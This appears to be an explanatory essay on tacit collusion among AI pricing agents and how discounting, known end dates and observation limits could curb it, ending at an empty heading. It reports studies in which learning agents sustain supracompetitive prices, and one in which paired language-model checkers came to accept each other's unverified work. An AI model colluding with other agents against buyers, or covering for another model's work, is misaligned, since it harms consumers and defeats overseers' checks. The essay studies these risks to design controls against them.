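# Planning horizon, discounting and observation as controls on tacit collusion among AI agents

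## Tacit collusion and the three things it depends on

Tacit collusion occurs when competitors keep prices high together without agreeing to do so. For example, two online shops that sell similar phone cables might each use an AI agent to set prices. Every morning, each agent posts a new price after seeing what the other shop charged the day before. The agents exchange no messages, and their owners have asked them only to earn profit. Even so, both prices may settle well above the competitive level, because each agent expects a price cut today to start a price war tomorrow.

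Economists worked out this logic for human firms long before firms delegated pricing to software. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) warn that the term "tacit collusion" is misleading because it need not involve anything a lawyer would recognise as collusion. They say "tacit coordination" might be a better term. Antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, so tacit collusion tends to fall outside it.

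### Measuring how high a price is

The *stage game* is the single round that the agents repeat, in which they choose prices simultaneously in the morning and earn that day's profits. The *competitive benchmark* is the Nash equilibrium of that round, a pair of prices at which neither agent could have earned more that day by changing only its own price. If the cables were identical and cost $1 each to supply, the benchmark would be $1. Shops whose products differ a little keep some customers even when they charge more, so their benchmark lies above cost. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated market, reused in later experiments, where a unit costs 1 and the benchmark price is about 1.47. The *monopoly outcome*, the prices that a single owner of both shops would choose, has a margin about twice as large.

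Any price or profit above the competitive benchmark is *supracompetitive*, whatever its cause. To compare markets, Calvano and colleagues put profit on a scale, the *profit gain*:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller once behaviour has settled, πᴺ is the profit at the competitive benchmark and πᴹ is the profit under monopoly. If each seller would earn $100 a day in competition and $150 under monopoly, a daily profit of $140 gives Δ = 0.8. Small values of Δ are weak evidence of collusion, because the agents in that study could choose only from a grid of 15 prices that left out the exact competitive benchmark. Rounding up to the next price on the grid gives a Δ of about 0.12 without any collusion.

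### What makes a high price collusive

Suppose both shops charge the monopoly price and each earns $150 a day. If one agent cuts its price to around $1.65, it takes many of its rival's customers and earns roughly $185 that day, a gain of $35. But if the rival responds by dropping to the competitive price, the agent earns $100 instead of $150 on every following day, and the $50 it loses on the first of those days is already more than it gained from the cut.

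*Grim trigger* is the simplest strategy of this type: keep the price high until someone deviates, then play the competitive benchmark for ever. Ivaldi and colleagues describe harsher ones, such as temporary price wars that push profits below the competitive level, or retaliation aimed at a single firm. In the *Compagnie Maritime Belge* case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted rival's vessels. Any retaliation must cost the deviator more than it gained by cutting its price, and the other firms must find it in their own interest to carry it out. The second condition matters because a price war also hurts the firms that start it, and a threat they would not carry out does not deter deviation.

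*Tacit collusion* is a supracompetitive outcome sustained, without any agreement, by the expectation that deviating will bring punishment later. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a wider definition of algorithmic collusion, which covers any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. The wider definition has some merit, because buyers pay the same price whatever sustains it, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to bring the price down.

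### The three levers

Punishment lies in the future and responds to the past. That gives three places at which to interfere with it.

One of the three things is how much weight an agent puts on the future. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value today, in dollars, of a dollar that arrives one period later. A *myopic* agent, with δ = 0, cuts its price to earn $185 now instead of $150, because it gives no weight to the price war that follows.

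A known *end date* also undermines tacit collusion. On the last day no punishment can follow, so both agents cut their prices. Both can foresee this, so on the day before they have no future high price to protect, and they cut then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the first.

The remaining control is observation. An agent cannot punish a price cut it never sees, cannot distinguish from weak demand, or has forgotten by the time it sets its next price.

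These arguments are about which outcomes can be equilibria. Removing the agents' stake in the future, their uncertainty about when the interaction ends, or their ability to observe rivals should make tacit collusion impossible, or at least harder. Having all three does not guarantee collusion because, as Ivaldi and colleagues concede, theory is little help in predicting which of the many possible equilibria a given industry will reach. Real agents also don't always reason as the theory assumes. Still, some results are encouraging. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language model sellers settled about 22% above the competitive benchmark in a representative run when their instructions set δ at 0.95, and close to the benchmark when the instructions set it at 0.

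### Six things that people call a horizon

Much confusion in this subject comes from the word "horizon", which researchers use for quantities that can move independently of one another.

| Quantity | What it measures | For the two shops |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor (δ) | Weight on a payoff one period later | At δ = 0.95, tomorrow's dollar counts as 95 cents |
| Effective horizon | Roughly how many periods ahead still matter, 1/(1−δ) | 20 days at δ = 0.95, 100 days at δ = 0.99 |
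| Episode length | Rounds in one run before it stops or resets | A simulation of 2,000 trading days |
| Depth of lookahead | Steps that a planner works through explicitly before acting | Five days of imagined price moves |
| Memory | Past rounds on which an action can depend | Yesterday's prices only |
| Task length | How long a job the system can complete, in human working time | Hours of skilled work on the shop's software |

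The effective horizon is the sum of the weights on all future periods, 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ). Payoffs beyond this horizon still count. With δ = 0.95, the horizon is 20 days, and a payoff 20 days away still counts for about 36% of its face value. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with limited data, uses the same formula for its "effective planning horizon", but *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses nearly the same name for a different quantity, which determines how much experience a learning algorithm needs to solve a task.

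Interpreting a discount factor also requires knowing the length of a period. Ivaldi and colleagues derive δ from the interest rate R per period as 1/(1+R). A firm that borrows at 5% a year and resets its prices daily therefore has a daily δ of about 0.9999 and an effective horizon of about 7,500 days. If one simulated round represents a day, the sellers with δ = 0.95 are very impatient compared with that firm.

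Lowering δ can also shift behaviour one way and then back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with an agent choosing between two branches. In one version, the agent takes the left branch when δ is below 0.5 and the right branch when it is above. In another, the right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50, so its value is 50δ − 50δ². That value is zero both for an agent that ignores the future (δ = 0) and for one that weighs all periods equally (δ = 1), and only agents with δ in between choose the right branch.

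The length of a simulation's episodes need not determine how far ahead its agents plan. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, trained simulated power generators in episodes of 2,000 market rounds with δ = 0.99. The effective horizon was 100 rounds, and longer episodes would not have made the agents more patient. Agents can treat the end of an episode as an end date only if they know when it comes. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, ran their markets for 50 rounds but kept that number from the agents to imitate a game without end. They gave the agents market data from the previous 15 rounds, but information from earlier rounds could survive in the notes that each agent wrote to its future self and revised every round.

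Memory and patience can also vary independently. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study remembered only one round of prices but had an effective horizon of 20 rounds. A short memory is less of a handicap than one might expect, because the previous round's prices alone can reveal that someone has just deviated.

Lookahead depth is similarly misleading, because a planner that simulates only a few steps can add to the last one an estimate of everything that comes after. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes such a planner and tests it on a control task with lookaheads of one, five and nine steps. One step did substantially worse than five, while five and nine eventually performed alike. Shortening that planner's search from nine steps to five would therefore have done very little to make it short-sighted, since the estimate still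 covers the later steps.

Task length is the horizon that appears most often in AI news. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time human experts need, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR says that this is not how long the model can act on its own. The time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and METR's update of November 2026 adds far longer tasks. That growth is not an increase in patience. A model that can finish a week of programming can still be instructed to count only today's profit, whereas each seller in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment was a table of 3,375 numbers that could only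 set a price, yet its discount factor δ was 0.95. Greater ability may, however, make a model better at working out that punishment will follow.

### Beyond shop prices

The argument requires agents that meet repeatedly, a temptation to defect and some way to respond when another agent does, none of which is specific to prices. Most of the evidence concerns pricing, and firms are already adopting generative AI tools for it. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the adopters.

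The same authors find similar behaviour among language models that bid in auctions. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, firms chose quantities of two goods, and in the clearest runs they divided the market, each keeping to one good. An agent that had left a market never went back, although re-entry would have been profitable in the short run. In finance, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaced the informed speculators in a model market with reinforcement learners, which sustained supracompetitive profits without agreement, communication or intent. Agents assigned to check one another can behave similarly. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of language models came to accept each other's unverified work under a reward that favoured acceptance.

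### Punishment or something else

All three levers act on the threat of punishment. They should not lower a high price that has another cause, and the price alone does not reveal its cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues as evidence of tacit collusion. In that study, margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after algorithmic pricing arrived. The algorithms had no explicit channel of communication, which rules out one explanation, but a rise in margins cannot by itself show that the threat of retaliation contributed.

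An experimenter can do better by making one trained agent deviate and watching how the others react. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou applied this *forced-deviation test* to three simulated electricity markets with high bids. In two of them, the rivals lowered their bids, cutting into the deviator's profit, and later returned to their earlier bids. In the third, they did not. The researchers then retrained the agents with a discount factor near zero and a much shorter memory. The punishments disappeared, as expected from theory, but the high bids mostly remained.

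Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute this to congestion on the grid. When transmission lines are full, some generators' output is hard to replace, so a high bid is profitable even for a generator that considers only the current round. They also compare prices with those that would result if every generator bid its marginal cost, a stricter standard than the Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Some of the prices they count as supracompetitive may therefore be Nash equilibrium prices in a market where competition is weak.

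Bad learning is another possible source of profits above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues point to an older experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which algorithms with neither foresight nor memory restricted output even more than algorithms that had both. Such agents cannot be responding to a threat, so they had probably failed to find their best strategy. Calvano and colleagues are not very worried about such cases because they expect firms to soon discard software that optimises so badly. Dou and colleagues trace the profits of their trading agents to punishment strategies when noise trading risk is low and information-insensitive investors (those who do not trade on information) are very prevalent, and to a bias in learning under other conditions. When the profits come from a bias that the agents share, an owner who sees only the profits has little reason to look for the fault,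 and so may not discard the software.

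## How much patience collusion needs

The threat of punishment can hold a price up only if agents give enough weight to later profits. The weight required depends on three profits from the stage game.

### The critical discount factor

Suppose both sellers play grim trigger. Write πᶜ for a seller's profit per period while both keep the high price and πᴰ for its profit in the one period when it undercuts its rival. As before, πᴺ is its profit at the competitive benchmark, and the weights on all periods add up to 1/(1−δ). A seller that never deviates therefore expects profits worth πᶜ/(1−δ). A seller that cuts its price today collects πᴰ once and πᴺ in every later period. Keeping the price high is at least as good when

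$$\frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi^D + \frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives πᶜ ≥ (1−δ)πᴰ + δπᴺ, and solving for δ gives the *critical discount factor*:

$$\delta \;\ge\; \delta^* = \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}$$

The top of the fraction is the seller's gain on the day of the cut, and the bottom is that gain plus the seller's daily loss during the punishment. For the two cable shops, the gain is $35 and the daily loss is $50, so δ* = 35/85, or about 0.41.

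If a seller gains nothing by cutting its price today, it gains nothing from more complicated deviations either. Every day of collusion is the same as the one before, so waiting until next week to cut doesn't help. Once the punishment has begun, both sellers are at the Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so neither can do better by raising its price alone.

Experimenters often strip the pricing problem down to a prisoner's dilemma, in which "cooperate" stands for keeping the price high and "defect" for cutting it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used these payoffs:

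| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R | 12 |
| Agent defects | 50 | 25 |

The formula becomes δ* = (50 − R)/25. When mutual cooperation pays R = 32, the threshold is 18/25 = 0.72. It falls to 0.40 at R = 40 and to 0.08 at R = 48. At R = 48, even an agent that values the next round at a tenth of the present one could sustain cooperation, so no single positive value of δ is low enough to rule out cooperation in every market.

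### What patience makes possible

Friedman (1971) generalized this argument in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Players who discount the future little enough can sustain any outcome that pays each of them more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game, by threatening to play that equilibrium forever after a deviation. The threat is credible because no player gains by departing from a Nash equilibrium alone. Game theorists call an equilibrium *subgame perfect* when its threats are credible in this way at every point in the game.

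*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) contains the best-known extension, a "folk theorem" that covers outcomes both worse and better than the competitive benchmark. The lower limit is each player's *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player that responds as well as it can. With two players, any pair of average payoffs that the stage game can generate and that gives both players more than their minimax can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium once δ is close enough to 1.

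In the strategies their proof constructs, the two players respond to a deviation by holding each other to the minimax for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the original path. Any deviation during those rounds restarts the count. A player may receive a lower payoff while punishing than at the competitive benchmark, but refusing to punish delays the return to good payoffs, so both players carry out the punishment.

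Games with three or more players need a further condition, because the players who carry out a punishment may have to be rewarded for it afterwards. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three players always receive identical payoffs, so rewarding the punishers also rewards the player they are punishing. However patient the players are, no equilibrium pushes the average payoff below 1/4, even though the minimax payoff is 0.

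None of this makes cooperation certain. In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, two agents can always cooperate and earn 40 each per round. They can also take turns defecting, which averages 31 each per round, or always defect and earn 25. All three are equilibria, and mutual defection remains one at every δ because neither agent gains by cooperating alone.

### Whether cooperating is worth the risk

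The payoff of 12 to a lone cooperator does not appear in the formula for δ*. In theory, an agent playing grim trigger knows that its partner is doing the same, so it never expects to receive the 12. A real agent can't be sure of this, so how much it would lose by guessing wrong should affect what it does.

One way to measure this risk is to imagine that each agent chooses between just two strategies, grim trigger and always defecting. Take R = 40 and δ = 0.75 again, where the weights on all rounds add up to 4:

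- Two agents playing grim trigger earn 40 × 4 = 160 each.
- Two agents that always defect earn 25 × 4 = 100 each.
- If one plays grim trigger and the other always defects, the defector earns 50 once and 25 afterwards, which is worth 125. The cooperator earns 12 once and 25 afterwards, worth 87.

Grim trigger scores 35 more than defecting against a partner that also plays grim trigger, and 13 less against a partner that always defects. If p is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, the two strategies are equally good when 35p = 13(1 − p), or p = 13/48, about 0.27.

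That number is the size of the *basin of attraction* of always defecting. An agent should defect if it thinks the chance of meeting a cooperator is below 27%, and cooperate if it thinks the chance is higher. Cooperation is *risk dominant* when the basin is smaller than one half, which means grim trigger is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. Setting p to one half and solving for δ gives a second, higher threshold, which for this payoff table is (63 − R)/38.

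Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 New York University undergraduates play these games for money, with δ as the chance that another round would follow. The last column below gives the share who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all the games they played.

| R | Critical δ | δ needed for risk dominance | Basin of always defecting at δ = 0.75 | Human cooperation at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
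| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 85% |

At R = 32, the students were barely patient enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and most of them defected. Across the games where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, first-round cooperation fell from 31% to 22% after more than a hundred rounds of play, while it rose from 47% to 71% where cooperation was risk dominant.

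The size of the basin of defecting also predicted behaviour better than the distance between δ and its critical value. With R = 48 and δ = 0.5, δ is 0.42 above the critical value. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, it is only 0.35 above, yet the students cooperated more (61% against 39%), and the basin is smaller (0.27 against 0.38).

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, later pooled data from 15 papers and found the same pattern. In one of the games they highlight for its low cooperation, δ was 0.75, well above the critical value of 0.5. But a player who cooperated alone lost eight times as much as it would have gained from mutual cooperation, so cooperating made sense only for a player at least 80% sure of having a cooperative partner.

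It is less clear that the basin predicts what software will do. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, gave the same payoff table to agents trained by *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, about 60% of human choices were cooperative, compared with 0.35% of the Q-learners' choices. The basin describes an agent that considers what its partner is likely to do. A Q-learner has no beliefs about its partner to begin with and must find cooperation by trial and error while its partner is also experimenting.

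### What moves the threshold

The number of sellers has the clearest effect. Suppose n sellers offer identical goods at the same cost and share a collusive profit π equally. A seller that undercuts by a cent takes the whole market for one period, so πᴰ = π, πᶜ = π/n and πᴺ = 0. The critical discount factor is then

$$\delta^* = \frac{\pi - \pi/n}{\pi} = 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

Two sellers need a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, two sellers with δ around 0.6 could hold the monopoly price, but adding a third would push the price down to cost.

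The profit π cancels out of this formula, so sellers of identical goods who can sustain any collusive price can sustain the monopoly price too. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that this all-or-nothing result is special to their simple case. When products differ, a higher collusive price needs more patience. Suppose each of two shops has no costs and sells 150 units, minus one for every dollar of its own price, plus half a unit for every dollar of its rival's. The competitive benchmark is $100 and the monopoly price is $150. Working through the formula with the most profitable price cut at each level gives:

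| Collusive price | Profit from colluding | Profit from the best price cut | Critical δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $109 | $10,410 | $10,455 | 0.10 |
| $125 | $10,938 | $11,289 | 0.27 |
| $150 | $11,250 | $12,656 | 0.53 |

The threshold shrinks towards zero as the collusive price approaches the benchmark, because a shop there gains almost nothing by undercutting. In a market like this one, reducing δ from 0.6 to 0.1 would lower the highest price the shops could sustain from $150 to about $109, so some collusion would remain. Buyers would still get most of the benefit of ending collusion entirely, but anyone testing such a control should expect prices to fall gradually as δ falls.

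Less patient sellers can collude if they can threaten a punishment harsher than grim trigger's return to competition. Abreu (1988) developed a general theory of the most effective punishments. A central idea is that the other players can respond to any deviation, whatever happened before, by switching to the equilibrium that is worst for the deviator. For oligopolies, *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) derives a simple "stick-and-carrot" form, with a severe punishment and then a return to cooperation.

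The cable shops' threshold under grim trigger is 0.41, so that strategy fails at δ = 0.35. Suppose instead that both shops respond to a price cut with one day of price war, earning $50 each, and then return to the monopoly price. Profits from the second day after the cut are the same whether or not a shop deviated, so the comparison depends only on the day of the cut and the day after. Over those two days, colluding is worth 150 + 0.35 × 150 = $202.50, and cutting is worth 185 + 0.35 × 50 = $202.50. One day of price war is therefore just enough to deter a cut at this δ, although the threat of permanent competition is not.

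Both shops must also find it in their interest to carry out the price war when it is due. Taking part is worth 50 + 0.35 × 150 = $102.50. A shop that refuses gets whatever it earns that day, plus $17.50 for the fresh price war the next day. The threat is therefore credible if no shop could earn more than $85 on the day of the war by charging a different price. The market determines whether any war price is low enough to meet this condition.

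In the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger is already the strongest possible punishment, as Dal Bó and Fréchette note in their survey, because an agent can always guarantee itself 25 by defecting. The values 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08 are therefore the lowest δ that can sustain cooperation in every round. Grim trigger is also the strongest punishment when sellers offer identical goods, because a seller can always avoid a loss by declining to match a price below cost. When products differ, collusion can need less patience than the grim-trigger threshold implies, so a cap on δ set just below that threshold may not be low enough to prevent it.

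Changes in the market also affect the threshold. For two sellers of identical goods, Ivaldi and colleagues calculate how it moves from 0.5. If there is a 20% chance each period that a newcomer enters and competes the profit away, the threshold rises to 1/(2 − 0.2), or about 0.56. If demand grows by 5% a period, it falls to about 0.48, because sellers have more to lose later. If demand swings randomly by 20% either way, it rises to about 0.55, because sellers are most tempted to undercut when sales are unusually high.

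### How quickly rivals can react

A firm's δ gets closer to 1 as the period gets shorter. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the yearly δ is 1/1.1, or 0.91. A year has 8,760 hours, so the hourly δ is 0.91 raised to the power 1/8,760, which is about 0.99999.

The relevant period for discounting is the time rivals take to respond, since a seller that undercuts them keeps the extra profit until they do. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if two sellers of identical goods fix their prices for T periods at a time, the threshold for δ rises from 1/2 to (1/2)^(1/T). Equivalently, δᵀ must be at least 1/2, so a dollar received T periods from now must be worth at least 50 cents today. For shops that reprice every 30 days, the daily δ must be at least 0.977.

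Discounted at 10% a year, a dollar takes more than seven years to lose half its value. Two sellers of identical goods would have to take longer than that to respond to each other's price cuts before ordinary impatience could stop them colluding. Ten sellers would have to take over a year, and a hundred would have to take more than five weeks. Software that reprices every hour responds far faster than this. If collusion fails among such sellers, the cause is probably something else, such as undetected price cuts, new entrants or the difficulty of settling on a price without talking.

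One way to discourage collusion is to hold larger, less frequent auctions, which make each contract more tempting to win and delay any retaliation. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government's bulk buying of vaccines as an example.

A designer could also discourage collusion by making the agents impatient, but the impatience would have to be extreme. For two agents that sell identical goods and reprice hourly, the designer might set the discount factor δ at 0.35, well below the threshold of 0.5. Each agent would then value a dollar an hour from now at 35 cents and a dollar a day from now at 0.35²⁴, or roughly a hundred-billionth of a dollar. No owner values money that way, so this setting would restrict the agent rather than describe its owner's interests.

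The restriction also has to apply per round rather than per hour. Suppose an agent's instructions have it value a dollar an hour from now at 35 cents, and its owner then lets it reprice every minute. The δ for one minute is 0.35^(1/60), or about 0.98, so collusion is possible again even though the agent's hourly discount rate has not changed.

### When one agent is less patient than the other

So far both agents have had the same δ. If their δs differ but they split the profit equally, both face the same threshold, so collusion requires the less patient agent's δ to meet it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* models pricing this way. Two sellers play grim trigger with a single collusive price, and the less patient one has the stronger reason to deviate.

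An unequal split of the market can sustain collusion when an equal split can't. For identical goods, Ivaldi and colleagues show that a seller with market share s will keep to the collusive price if its discount factor δ is at least 1 − s. Suppose two sellers have discount factors of 0.4 and 0.7. An equal split fails because 0.4 is less than 0.5. If the impatient seller gets 60% of the market, its threshold drops to 0.4 and the patient seller's rises to 0.6, so both sellers meet their thresholds. Adding the two conditions shows that some split works whenever the two discount factors sum to at least 1.

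This kind of deal fails if one agent is fully myopic (δ = 0), because that agent would need the whole market and its rival would have nothing left to protect. An agent that is only impatient can end up with the larger share because it is harder to satisfy. Unequal patience should still make tacit collusion less likely, since sellers may struggle to reach a 60–40 split without talking, but the theory does not rule collusion out.

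Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, found that two players with different discount factors can trade across time, with the impatient one taking its profits early and the patient one taking them later. Both can end up better off than under any fixed division of the profits.

Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, used a game that makes the gain easy to calculate. In each round, two players can coordinate on an outcome that pays 6 to one and 1 to the other, or on its mirror image. If they fail to coordinate, both get nothing. If one player has δ = 0.3 and the other δ = 0.9, and they take turns getting 6, starting with the impatient player, their discounted averages are about 4.8 and 3.4 respectively. If the impatient player instead gets 6 for the first two rounds and the patient player gets 6 in every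 later round, the averages are about 5.6 and 5.1. These add up to more than 10, although the two players' combined payoff in any round is at most 7. People playing for money with these discount factors mostly found this kind of arrangement, but they could chat before each game, so their coordination was not tacit.

Lehrer and Pauzner also prove that many such trades cannot be equilibria, however patient the players are, even when both would get more than their minimax payoffs. A player who has already had its high-payoff rounds may have too little future payoff at stake to keep cooperating. This problem doesn't arise in the coordination game, because the impatient player's only alternative to a payoff of 1 is 0. A seller, however, can always undercut. With identical goods and δ = 0.3, it would do so as soon as its share settled below 70%, so a patient rival that gave up early profits in return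 for most of the market later would never get that larger share.

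## What a known end or a change of partners does

The thresholds for δ assume that there is always another round. If both agents know which round is last, even δ = 1 may not sustain collusion.

### Working back from the last round

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with R = 40 exactly four times. In round four, defecting pays 50 rather than 40 against a partner that cooperates, and 25 rather than 12 against one that defects. There is no later round for punishment, so both defect whatever happened before. In round three, each agent therefore expects to earn 25 in the next round whatever it does now, so it considers only the current payoff and defects. The same reasoning applies to round two and then to round one. Each agent earns 100 in total instead of the 160 from mutual cooperation. In a game of 100 rounds, each would earn 2,500 instead of 4,000.

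Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*. In the prisoner's dilemma, the result doesn't depend on ruling out empty threats. If two agents ever cooperated, there would be a last round in which either of them did. The agent cooperating in that round could earn more by defecting, and it would lose nothing later because its partner was going to defect in every later round anyway. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) therefore points out that every Nash equilibrium of the finite game leads to defection in every round.

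### Why a random end is different

If the game instead continues after each round with probability 0.75, its expected length is again four rounds, but an agent that reaches round four still expects three more, just as it did in round one. Against a partner playing grim trigger, defecting gains 10 now and loses 15 in each later round, or 45 in expectation. In the game with a fixed end, the number of rounds left for punishment falls from three in round one to zero in round four.

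If each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, a payoff t rounds ahead arrives with probability 0.75ᵗ. An agent's expected total is then the same as for an agent with δ = 0.75 in a game that never stops, which is why Dal Bó and Fréchette could use the chance of another round as δ in their experiments. If the agent is also impatient, its own δ is multiplied by the chance of another round. An agent with δ = 0.99 that faces a 10% chance of stopping each round therefore behaves as if δ were about 0.89. The chance of stopping would have to be about 60% in every round to bring this effective δ below 0.40, the critical value for this game.

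The chance of stopping may also rise over time. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which the probability of continuing starts near 1 and falls towards 0.5 without ever reaching it. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone cooperator loses 3. If a lone defector gets 5, the critical discount factor is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. The probability of continuing eventually drops below 0.6, so cooperation fails from then on and therefore in every earlier round, even though no round is certain to be the last. If a lone defector gets 4, the critical discount factor is 0.5 and cooperation can survive.

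### Four ways around a known end

Backward induction rules out cooperation only if the stage game has a single equilibrium and the agents optimise exactly, can count the rounds and are certain about each other. Economists have found that relaxing any one of these conditions can restore cooperation.

**Several equilibria in the stage game.** If the last round can end in a better or a worse equilibrium, agents can make the better one a reward for earlier cooperation. Pricing in whole cents is enough to make this possible. Suppose the two cable shops sell identical cables that cost $1 each, to 1,000 buyers a day who will pay up to $1.50. A price of $1.00 is an equilibrium with no profit. At $1.02 each shop earns $10 a day, and a shop that undercuts to $1.01 sells twice as many cables at half the margin, so it also earns $10. Neither shop gains from a cut, so $1.02 is an equilibrium too.

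The shops can therefore charge $1.02 on the last day if nobody has cut prices before, and $1.00 if somebody has. That puts $10 at stake on the day before, which is enough to support $1.04. Ignoring discounting, the pattern continues:

| Days left, including today | Price | Each shop's profit today | Gain from undercutting by a cent | Later profit at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.02 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
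| 2 | $1.04 | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| 3 | $1.08 | $40 | $30 | $30 |
| 4 | $1.16 | $80 | $70 | $70 |
| 5 | $1.32 | $160 | $150 | $150 |
| 6 | $1.50 | $250 | $240 | $310 |

In a 30-day season, the shops could hold the monopoly price for the first 25 days. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved more generally that, under weak conditions, a long enough finite game has equilibria with average payoffs close to any that the folk theorem allows in the infinite game. Their theorem requires every player to have two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed that it is enough for one player to have two, provided that the threat this creates can be used to build a threat against the next player, and so on.

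**Slight doubt about the partner.** Kreps and colleagues suppose that one agent believes there is a small probability q that its partner can play only *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other agent's last move. If a rational partner defects after the other agent has cooperated, it reveals that it is not the tit-for-tat type, and by backward induction both defect from then on. The rational partner therefore does better to imitate tit-for-tat until close to the end. This gives the doubtful agent good reason to cooperate, whichever type it is facing.

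The number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, mutual defection gives each 0, a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator loses 1. The formula for the limit then confines defection to the last 73 rounds when q is 10% and to the last 703 when q is 1%, as long as the agents play an equilibrium that cannot be improved for one of them without hurting the other. These limits are very loose. When q is 100%, the formula allows ten rounds of defection, although defection should occur only in the last round.

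Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can survive even when both agents are rational and both know it, so long as one is unsure whether the other knows. But if the only uncertainty is about how one agent values the outcomes of a single round, both still defect in every round. It is hard to say which doubts are plausible for pricing software, but complete certainty seems unlikely because a firm can rarely inspect its rival's code.

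*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* considers doubt about the end date instead, and proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation. Anyone who wants to use an end date against collusion should therefore announce it to all the agents together, because telling each one separately may leave them unsure what the others know.

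*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) models players as machines with a limited number of internal states. Grim trigger needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. Defecting only in round 100 takes 100 states, because a machine whose partner always cooperates receives the same input every round and needs a separate state to count each one. Against such a partner, a machine with fewer than 100 states either defects by round 99 or never defects. With R = 40, defecting in round 99 gains 10 but loses 15 in round 100, a net loss of 5.

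According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, cooperation remains possible even when the automata have many more states than the game has rounds, as long as the number of states in one of them grows less than exponentially with the game's length. This exception may matter less for modern agents, which can often read the date instead of counting rounds.

Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, considered firms that settle for close to their best response. In a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds with R = 40, an agent that cooperates in the last round gives up 10 points, an average of 0.01 per round. An agent that tolerates losses of that size has no reason to start the unravelling by defecting in the last round.

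One objection is that a small average loss can add up to a large total loss in a long game. Benoît and Krishna describe a later result by Chou and Geanakoplos that answers this objection. When prices can vary continuously and the competitive equilibrium leaves room for both sellers to gain, any tolerance for total losses, however small, is enough to sustain collusion. In the previous section's example of shops with differentiated products, the benchmark price is $100 and the monopoly price is $150. If both shops charge $101 on the last day, each could gain only 56 cents by cutting its price, compared with a daily profit of about $10,050. If they forgo that gain, each has $49.50 to lose by undercutting the day before, which is enough to support a price of $109. The day before that they can sustain $128, and on every earlier day the full $150.

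Competing in every period is still an equilibrium in both shop examples, and an end date removes some of the support for high prices. But a designer who relies on backward induction to remove all of that support assumes a precision that real markets and agents may not have.

### What people do

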